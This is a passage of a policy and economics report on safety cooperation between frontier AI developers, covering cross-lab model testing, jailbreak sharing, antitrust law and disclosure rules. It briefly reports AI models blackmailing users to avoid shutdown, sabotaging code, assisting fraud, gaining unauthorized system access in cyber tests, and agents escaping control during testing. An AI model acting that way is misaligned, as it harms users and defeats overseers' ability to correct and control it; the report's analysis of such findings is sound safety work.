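The disagreement point in this bargain is what each company could have learned about its models without the other's help, which was quite a lot. Any customer can buy access to a public model and test it. Anthropic had already reported experiments in which models from across the industry, including its own, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

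The deal therefore added only a few benefits. The relaxed safeguards let the testers see how the models themselves behaved. A rival's verdict is also more believable than a company's own. Above all, each company had its models examined by people who had thought of different tests. Anthropic argued, in a passage that VentureBeat quotes, that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for test scenarios. OpenAI welcomed the tests of whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which it had not prioritized. The two sets of tests complemented each other, like the patents in the MPEG-2 pool.

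The companies also gave up little. Both spent staff time and computing power, and OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run. Each also showed a competitor some of its methods for finding faults, and let that competitor publish the faults it found. IBTimes UK ran the headline "Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan Terror Attacks and Attempted Blackmail".

Neither company handed over weights, training data or an unreleased model, any of which would have hurt it much more to share. OpenAI's report contains no promise to repeat the exercise. A company could have cheated by testing its rival carelessly, but that would have saved it only some staff time. The deal probably held because, as with the drug companies in MELLODDY, neither side had much to gain by breaking it.

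### The dispute over Claude Code

On August 1, after the tests had ended but before either report appeared, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in testing GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements, which it called standard in the industry.

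The two descriptions can both be true. *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* (Ha, 2025) relays a Wired report that OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare its own models with Claude at coding, writing and safety. Comparing coding ability helps a company compete, while comparing safety may help everyone, and a company can do both through the same connection. The model's owner sees only the questions, so it has to guess how its rival will use the answers.

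The team that lost access was separate from the one that ran the safety tests, according to All Global News. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated (TechBriefly, 2025). The timing is consistent with this, since the tests were over by early July and both companies still published their results in late August. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking, and its safety researcher Nicholas Carlini hoped to make the joint testing "something that happens more regularly".

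In a repeated deal, a party can punish cheating in one area by ending cooperation in another. Anthropic apparently chose not to. That choice kept a commercial dispute from ending the safety work, but it also meant that OpenAI didn't risk that work by breaking the commercial terms.

### The second deal that fell through

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a second exchange between the two companies, or of another developer joining them in one. The two companies came close to a second exchange in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. According to a Chinese news summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding, with each company getting API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and promising not to keep the other's data.

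The draft was more formal than the pilot but barely broader in scope, and the companies abandoned it. Nobody has said publicly why. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investment column, suggests that lawyers may have been the obstacle. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, and the model then does harm, the victims can use the warning in court to show that the company knew of the danger. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

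Musk's point is a good argument for testing, because a warning that exposes a company to lawsuits is hard to ignore. But the risk of lawsuits also gives the company a reason not to ask for the warning. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary. That goes too far, since the companies accepted much the same risk in 2025. They may have become more cautious as their models grew more capable, or they may have dropped the deal for some unrelated reason.

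In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). That effort was broader than an exchange of tests.

### Tests compared with checkpoints

A developer can run the same test suite on a rival's model for little more than the cost of computing, and it still has the suite afterwards. Copying a checkpoint is also cheap, but the recipient can sell it or build on it and take the sender's customers. Few customers would pay for a list of questions. Anthropic has since released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test other models, as open source (*Alignment Science Blog*), but it would be very surprising if the company also released the weights of its best model.

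Test results also go out of date quickly. A list of Opus 4's faults helped Anthropic improve its next model, but that model would have needed new tests. A company that took its results and left would soon want new ones, so it has little reason to leave. The same is true when companies share a checkpoint that newer models quickly overtake.

Access through an API protects a model's checkpoint from the tester but exposes the tests to the model's owner, because every question passes through the owner's computers. The owner could save the questions and train its next model to pass them, and the tester might not notice. The promise in the 2026 draft not to keep each other's data would have forbidden this, but neither company could easily have checked whether the other complied.

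The model's owner similarly worries that its answers could be used for distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Ehsan points out that anyone who can query a model can collect the answers needed. But safety tests produce few answers compared with what an ordinary paying customer could collect. OpenAI asked about 1,200 disguised questions per model, and its scheming tests came to 1,300 runs.

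The risk of embarrassment may be harder to manage, because the harm falls on the company that agreed to be tested. In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A right to veto publication would make a company more willing to open its models to evaluators, but it would also make a clean report much less convincing.

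An evaluator that sells no competing model can sometimes get closer access than a rival. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it spent several weeks showing outside assessors its test records and how it had tried to make the model dangerous. OpenAI would have had more to lose by explaining such methods to Anthropic.

### Would money have made the exchange bigger?

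The 2025 exchange needed no revenue split because both companies gained from it in roughly the same way. Suppose that testing each other's public models is worth 2 to the company with the stronger unreleased model (the leader) and 3 to its rival. These figures are invented because nobody has published an estimate. Under Nash's rule, the rival would pay the leader 0.5, so each would gain 2.5. But if negotiating the payment cost each company more than 0.5 in lawyers' and managers' time, both would be better off without it. Negotiation could easily cost that much if the companies can't put a price on a safety finding.

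A wider exchange might require a payment because one company would otherwise lose by it. Suppose that including unreleased models would leave the leader worse off by a further 1, because its rival would learn what was coming, and the rival better off by a further 7. The leader would refuse, and the companies would miss a further joint gain of 6. If the rival paid the leader 4, each would gain a further 3. On this view, the exchange stayed small because it included only what both companies were willing to share without payment.

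The record is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Both the pilot and the 2026 draft left out unreleased models, where a warning would be most useful because the developer could still delay the release. But secrecy and fear of lawsuits would also explain the omission. A payment can compensate a company for a cost it can estimate, but it's less helpful against a lawsuit of unknown size or the chance that a rival's engineers will learn something they can't forget.

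Paying with a share of revenue would also give the tester a reason to test gently or report vaguely. If Anthropic received a percentage of OpenAI's sales, it would lose money whenever it published a fault that drove OpenAI's customers away. Weak testing would be difficult to detect, because a careless evaluation is hard to distinguish from an honest one that found nothing. A fixed fee, owed whatever the tester found, would compensate the company that gave more without tying its income to its rival's reputation.

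## Coordination among frontier developers in 2026 and antitrust law

The 2025 tests were an arrangement between two companies, but frontier developers also cooperate in larger groups. By December 2026 they had a working agreement to share safety warnings, a plan for a common standards body and a set of promises to the White House. None of these is known to split revenue. A revenue split between rivals would raise much more suspicion under antitrust (competition) law than a shared warning would.

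### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and worrying capabilities such as skill at developing biological weapons.

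Frontier Model Forum members may use shared information only for safety and security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The permitted uses include designing tests, improving defenses and generating synthetic data to fine-tune a model that has a known safety gap. This last use comes closest to pooled training, though members share information about the gap, not the model itself. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols.

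*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the members enforce it, or whether they do. The Forum hasn't described any penalty for a member that stops sharing, or any payments between members. A member could read everyone else's warnings and keep its own worst jailbreak to itself. But it would gain little, because few customers would switch to a rival that had fixed one more jailbreak. The agreement probably holds for the same reason that the 2025 tests did.

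### Stopping rivals from copying a model's answers

The members also have a common opponent in Chinese competitors. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect when these competitors distilled their models. According to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a single account might look like an ordinary customer. Developers that compared account details and network addresses would have a better chance of spotting the pattern.

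Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it (quoted in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Just Security, August 2026).

A developer has little reason to withhold the names of suspicious accounts from its rivals, since a Chinese company that copies a rival's model will compete with that developer too. Joint action against distillation would be harder to sustain. The *Just Security* article suggests that developers might all limit powerful new models to trusted customers at first, because a copier needs access to only one of several comparable models. Any developer that ignored the limit could sell to everyone while the others waited.

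### A standards body and a White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, either through a standards body or by waiving antitrust rules. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Claims Journal reported that Lehane saw no need for a waiver and cited airlines as companies that already cooperate on safety. The two executives may have been talking about different kinds of cooperation, since sharing safety information is much easier to defend in court than slowing down together.

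The three companies tentatively call their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

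The founders modeled the Standards Authority on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. The law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises its rules. But a developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling models unless customers or insurers required membership. The founders have not said what powers it would have over a member that broke its standards.

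In September 2026, six companies also signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

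| Arrangement | What the companies exchange | Who checks | If a member stops | Payments between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | No known outside checker | No known penalty | None reported |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Common rules for tests, incident reports and auditors | Probably auditors that it certifies | Not yet settled | None reported |
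| White House accord | Nothing known; each makes the same promises to the government | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | No legal penalty | None reported |

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, attended the meeting that set the accord's deadlines. His presence may reassure the companies, but it does not give them antitrust immunity. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials knew about it and went along with it.

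### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts apply it in two ways. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se, which means that courts won't consider justifications for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to its benefits for customers, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

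Companies can defend an agreement on safety grounds only if they don't argue that competition itself is the danger. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument from an engineering society, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. Two developers could still argue that pooling their work gives customers a safer model than either could build alone, because that is an ordinary improvement in quality. An agreement to delay their models would be much harder to defend, however sincere their fears.

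The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk of joint research by guaranteeing that courts will use the rule of reason and by limiting damages to the actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. To get the lower limit, the partners must notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify, because the Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information.

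But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. It also excludes exchanges of sales and price figures that the research doesn't reasonably require. Developers who split revenue would have to know each other's sales, so they would be wise to give the figures to an independent accountant, as the owners of the MPEG-2 patents did.

There is little official guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which dated from 2000. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held 20% of the market or less, or a research collaboration that left at least three other capable research efforts. Two leading AI developers would probably have exceeded the 20% limit but might have qualified under the research provision.

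In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the Justice Department suggested information and data sharing as a possible topic. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, called new guidelines "key to promoting certainty", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). By August the agencies had issued nothing on AI security, according to the *Just Security* article. Developers can ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan, as the MPEG-2 owners did, but an answer often takes months.

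The government still pursues antitrust cases over some kinds of information sharing among rivals. In comments to the agencies, the American Action Forum cites the Justice Department's recent settlement with Agri Stats, which allegedly circulated data that helped meat producers raise prices.

### Revenue splits and fixed fees

Courts have dealt with revenue splits between rivals before. In 1940 the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, set up a joint company that fixed their prices and pooled their profits, dividing them in a set ratio. The Supreme Court ruled against the arrangement in 1969, partly because a newspaper that shares its profits with its rival has less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. The following year, Congress exempted some such newspaper agreements from antitrust law.

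A milder revenue split fared better in court. Before a 2003 strike in southern California, several supermarket chains agreed that any chain whose share of their combined sales rose during the strike would pay the others 15% of the extra revenue. In 2011 a federal appeals court refused to condemn the agreement without a full study of its effects, though it did not declare the agreement lawful. The court noted that the agreement was temporary and that the chains faced other competitors.

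The example of the two developers shows why the form of payment matters. When the firms earn 11 and 9 from the pooled work, the second owes 2 to the first under Nash's rule. It could pay this as a fixed fee, or the firms could pool their earnings of 20 and divide them 65 to 35. Either way, the first firm ends up with 13 and the second with 7.

If the first firm won a customer worth 1 from the second, it would keep the whole 1 under the fixed fee and 0.85 on the supermarkets' terms. If the firms pooled their revenue, the first firm would gain nothing, because the total would still be 20. It would then have no reason to cut its price or improve its model to win that customer, which is what antitrust law exists to prevent.

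Developers who wanted the Nash split would therefore be much safer with a fixed fee, but they would have to agree on it before knowing what the shared work was worth. If the second firm earned 7 instead of 9, it would still owe 2 and keep 5, only 1 more than it could earn alone. A revenue share would adjust automatically. No form of payment would make the most profitable deal in Werner and colleagues' market lawful, because in that deal the stronger firm pays the weaker one to close.

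### European law and the cap on the weaker model

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and its examples include agreements that limit "technical development". This is a serious problem for Werner and colleagues' training scheme, which caps the weaker firm's model. The cap is the clause most likely to break the law, but it also keeps the stronger firm in the deal.

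An agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful under Article 101 if it improves products, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than it needs to and leaves substantial competition. Customers gained in the worked example of the scheme, so the firms would have an argument on the second condition. They would find it harder to prove that nothing milder than the cap would work.

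EU competition law automatically exempts joint research between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that all partners generally get full access to the final results, which the capped scheme would deny to the weaker firm. Partners with a larger combined share have to assess for themselves whether their agreement is lawful, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they wrongly conclude that it is.

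The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also warn against exchanging details of future products that matter to customers. A developer that let a rival test an unreleased model could easily reveal such details. It could reduce the risk by having the tests run by an outside tester, or by a separate team that keeps the results from the rival's product managers.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, and so assured each other that none would clean its exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The Commission did not object to their standardizing the tank's filler neck or jointly developing software to control the dose. By the same reasoning, AI developers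 could probably agree on how to measure whether a model helps with biological weapons, but they probably could not agree to stop improving once they reach a certain score.

The table gives a rough ranking of what developers might do together. The details of an agreement could move it up or down.

| Joint action | Main legal concern | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and signs of attack | The exchange might also reveal prices or plans | Low |
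| Testing each other's released models | Much the same | Low |
| Sharing checkpoints or unreleased models for safety research | The recipient learns what its rival will sell next | Medium |
| Paying a fixed fee for safety work | The fee might really buy less competition | Medium |
| Splitting revenue from competing models | Each firm has less reason to win the other's customers | High |
| Delaying releases together | Customers get less, which a court may treat as illegal per se | High |

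The actions near the bottom are also the hardest to sustain without a court. A firm that defects from a joint delay wins customers from its partners, but it gains almost nothing by withholding a jailbreak it has found. Antitrust law is most suspicious of agreements in which firms give up profitable chances to compete, and those same chances tempt members to cheat. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement, so developers would be least likely to have an enforceable contract when they most needed one.

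### The Schiff–Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, before Amodei asked for help, Senators Schiff and Banks (2026) proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that cooperate against certain AI risks. The risks covered by their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* include theft or distillation of models by countries such as China, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the loss of human control over AI. Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a companion bill in the House.

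The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model, as long as they first sent the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. An earlier version, Latta's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covered exchanging information to coordinate such delays. The July text also covers the agreements themselves.

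A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. Even then, a court could stop the companies if the government showed that their plan was likely to increase the risks overall. The bill states that its protection for exchanging information doesn't permit price-fixing or dividing up a market. It doesn't repeat this for joint delays, even though they pose a greater danger to customers, but the exclusive-purpose test would still apply to them.

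The exemption would give little protection to an agreement to split revenue. The bill defines assistance to include software and data, so it might cover a checkpoint that one developer sent another for safety testing. But the recipient could use the checkpoint only for a covered security purpose, and would need internal controls against other uses. A recipient that used the checkpoint to build a better commercial product would lose the protection. The bill would therefore mostly protect exchanges that produce no new revenue to split. A fee that covered the cost of testing might qualify, but a percentage of the partner's sales would be hard to justify as a security measure.

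The bill's prospects were unclear in the autumn. Claims Journal carried a report on September 15 that lawmakers had added it to the annual defense bill. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, described the exemption as one that senators had secured earlier in the year. By early December, no report had appeared that Congress had passed it. An American exemption would not bind the European Commission or protect a developer from lawsuits by people its model had harmed.

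Many antitrust specialists would prefer guidance to an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about this in November. The most common answer was that existing law can handle safety cooperation but advice from the agencies would help. One contributor argued that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can amend a bad law. The *Just Security* article argues that guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. It cites cybersecurity, where the agencies published a reassuring statement in 2014 and Congress still found it necessary to pass an exemption in 2015.

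### Would coordination entrench the largest developers?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, called the large companies' proposals "a cartel by another name". Yildirim quotes his complaint that the dominant companies want to write the safety rules for everyone else. Ferguson similarly said in September that companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers to entry. Smaller developers had objected in August that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the companies at the White House meeting on those rules.

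The objection applies even if large companies choose a standard because they sincerely think it is right. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $50 million would spend 20%. Nash's rule doesn't protect smaller competitors either, because it counts only the gains of the companies negotiating. Under the rule, a deal that ruined a smaller competitor outside the negotiation would rank the same as one that left it unharmed.

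Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill reply that smaller developers would gain the most from it. They can't use the Forum's agreement, which covers only Forum members, and they have fewer lawyers to tell them what they may share. The *Just Security* article makes this case, though its authors helped shape the bill through the Law Reform Institute. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the harm from unclear law is easy to miss because it consists of collaborations that companies never start.

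These replies are convincing about warnings, because a small developer that receives a list of jailbreaks is better off, and the Forum has said it intends to try sharing with other frontier companies. They are less convincing about a standards body that three of the largest developers design for themselves. The founders could answer much of the objection by giving smaller companies votes, scaling fees to revenue and publishing the standards.

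It's also unclear how much antitrust law holds developers back. Meserole's testimony is good evidence that it has slowed the work on distillation, and Felstead suggests that it may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. But the Forum's members have shared jailbreaks since 2025 without any reported legal challenge, and OpenAI sees no need for a waiver. Even the *Just Security* article, which calls antitrust fears a central obstacle, says that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company that would rather keep its unreleased models secret can cite antitrust law as a respectable reason, and it would still want to keep them secret if an exemption removed that reason.

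## Disclosure duties and the developers' own incentives

A developer can't always keep its safety work secret, even if it wants to. By December 2026, California, the European Union and US securities law all required large AI companies to reveal something about their models' dangers, and a New York law was due to take effect in January 2027. A developer can't charge a rival for information it has to publish anyway, or threaten to withhold it, so these laws affect any bargain between the two.

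### What developers must reveal

| Law | What a large developer discloses | Who sees it | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, risks from internal use, serious incidents | The public sees the framework and model reports; a state office sees the rest | January 1, 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, plus filings with the state | The public and a state regulator | January 1, 2027 | About the same as California's |
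| EU AI Act | A report on each model's risks and safeguards, serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Finances, major contracts, risks that matter to investors | Everyone | When a company files to sell shares to the public | Lawsuits by investors and regulators |

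California's law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

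A rival can read these documents for free, but not the more useful reports that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Neither report is public, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a checkpoint counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer whose partner secretly copied its weights would usually have nothing to report.

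Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls the law a critical first step but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Under SB 53, giving a model to another company mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so two developers could test each other's unreleased models without having to publish a report on them. They could also strengthen their deal by each writing a promise to exchange tests into its safety framework, because breaking that promise would then violate the law. Either developer could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so its partner would find out.

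New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments bring the law closer to California's. They also let the state's Department of Financial Services write and enforce detailed rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, although the governor's office had earlier announced up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

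In Europe, providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the market. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) encourages collaboration between developers, but rivals learn little directly from the reports because they go to a regulator.

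Securities filings are public and can be surprisingly frank. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, includes more than 90 pages on risks. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the filing disclosed that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then read someone's personal information. An amendment reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

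Investors can sue if such a filing misstates or leaves out something important to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing reveals much less about the risks to everyone else. The financial figures are still useful for bargaining, because two developers that both published them could check what each earned without a deal and would have one less thing to argue about. They would still have to guess the value of each other's safety work. A developer that sold shares to the public would also probably have to disclose a large revenue split with a rival, because it would be a major contract.

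Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps if developers let them publish freely. In October 2026 the developers tried to limit this, partly out of concern that reviewers who work inside the companies might carry secrets to a rival. According to Stan, OpenAI said it usually removes confidential details but doesn't want to approve whole reports. Anthropic said it lets evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones.

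One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two companies at once. That might protect secrets, but it would rule out the people best placed to judge whether two partners were contributing equally.

### How a disclosure law changes the bargain

In the running example, the two developers earn 10 and 4 alone and 20 together. By defecting, they could earn 16 or 14 for one period. Suppose a new law makes both of them publish some of their safety work, which gives each firm 1 of the 6 units of surplus without any deal. They now earn 11 and 5 alone, and a deal adds only 4. Splitting that equally gives them 13 and 7, the same as before the law.

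But the deal is now harder to sustain. A firm keeps to it if its discount factor is at least (D − s)/(D − d), where D is its payoff from defecting, s from sharing and d without a deal. The first firm now needs

(16 − 13) / (16 − 11) = 0.6

instead of 0.5, and the second needs

(14 − 7) / (14 − 5) = 0.78

instead of 0.7. Each firm has less to lose by cheating because it would go on benefiting from what the law makes its rival publish.

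| Law | Payoffs without a deal | Payoffs from defecting | Nash split | First firm needs | Second firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 4 | 16 and 14 | 13 and 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Disclosure worth 1 to each firm | 11 and 5 | 16 and 14 | 13 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Disclosure worth 2 to the second firm only | 10 and 6 | 16 and 14 | 12 and 8 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Penalty of 3 for defecting | 10 and 4 | 13 and 11 | 13 and 7 | 0 | 0.57 |
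| Disclosure worth 1 to each, and a penalty of 3 | 11 and 5 | 13 and 11 | 13 and 7 | 0 | 0.67 |

A disclosure law could therefore reduce the total amount that developers share. At a discount factor of 0.65, the firms could sustain a deal without the law by adjusting the split to 12.3 and 7.7. With the law, no split can sustain a deal at a discount factor below 0.71, so their joint gain would be 2 instead of 6. Less patient firms, with a discount factor of 0.6, couldn't sustain a deal even without the law, so the law would raise their joint gain from 0 to 2.

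This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a firm that defects earns as much as before. That firm must still publish what the law requires, so its partner loses less and remains a stronger competitor. The first firm would return to 0.5 if its payoff from defecting fell by 1, and the second would return to 0.7 if its payoff fell by 2.3.

Public reports could also expose cheating sooner. At a discount factor of 0.8, the Nash split fails if a breach takes two periods to notice. If the reports required by law cut that delay to one period, the split would hold even after disclosure had raised the required discount factor to 0.78.

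Penalties for defecting help more directly. A penalty of 3 would remove the first firm's gain from defecting, so it would share even in the last round. For the second firm, the penalty would have to be 7.

Real fines are far smaller than a penalty of 3 units. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year. If the first firm's 10 units represented that revenue, a penalty of 3 would be about $20 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in as revenue in eight minutes. Europe's fine of 3% of revenue would be about 0.3 units for the first firm and would lower its requirement from 0.50 to 0.47.

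These laws also don't punish a developer for sending its partner second-rate data. SB 53 comes closest, by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to public statements, so a developer that gave its partner a doctored test result might break it. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the cheated partner would have to persuade the state to act. An employee might report the violation to the attorney general first, because the law forbids contracts that stop safety staff from doing so.

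Older laws may be a bigger threat. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, including when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. It wants damages and a court order to stop such testing.

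### Companies with a mission

So far, this report has treated a firm's payoffs as money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) considered what else might lead AI companies to cooperate on safety. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when mutual cooperation is worth more, and when a company loses less by cooperating with one that cheats. It also helps if a company gains less by cheating and if everyone is worse off when nobody cooperates. All three researchers had ties to OpenAI at the time.

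Most of these factors correspond to parts of the condition for a repeated deal. More valuable cooperation raises s, less profitable cheating lowers D, and a worse outcome without cooperation lowers d. A disclosure law that raises d has the opposite effect to the last factor.

A company's mission might change these payoffs. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose. OpenAI's business took the same legal form in October 2025, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. The directors of such a company can more easily defend helping a rival fix a dangerous model, even if the company doesn't profit.

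Suppose the second developer counts the safety lost without a deal as a loss of 2. It still earns 4 alone, but values that outcome at only 2. Nash's rule then gives 14 to the first firm and 6 to the second, which is 1 less than the second would get if it ignored the safety loss. The deal also becomes easier to keep, since the first firm needs a discount factor of only 0.33 and the second 0.67.

A developer with a real mission therefore has a reason to hide it while negotiating the split, then to advertise it when its partner wonders whether it will cheat. A developer without a mission can claim to have one, so the partner can't learn much from mission statements.

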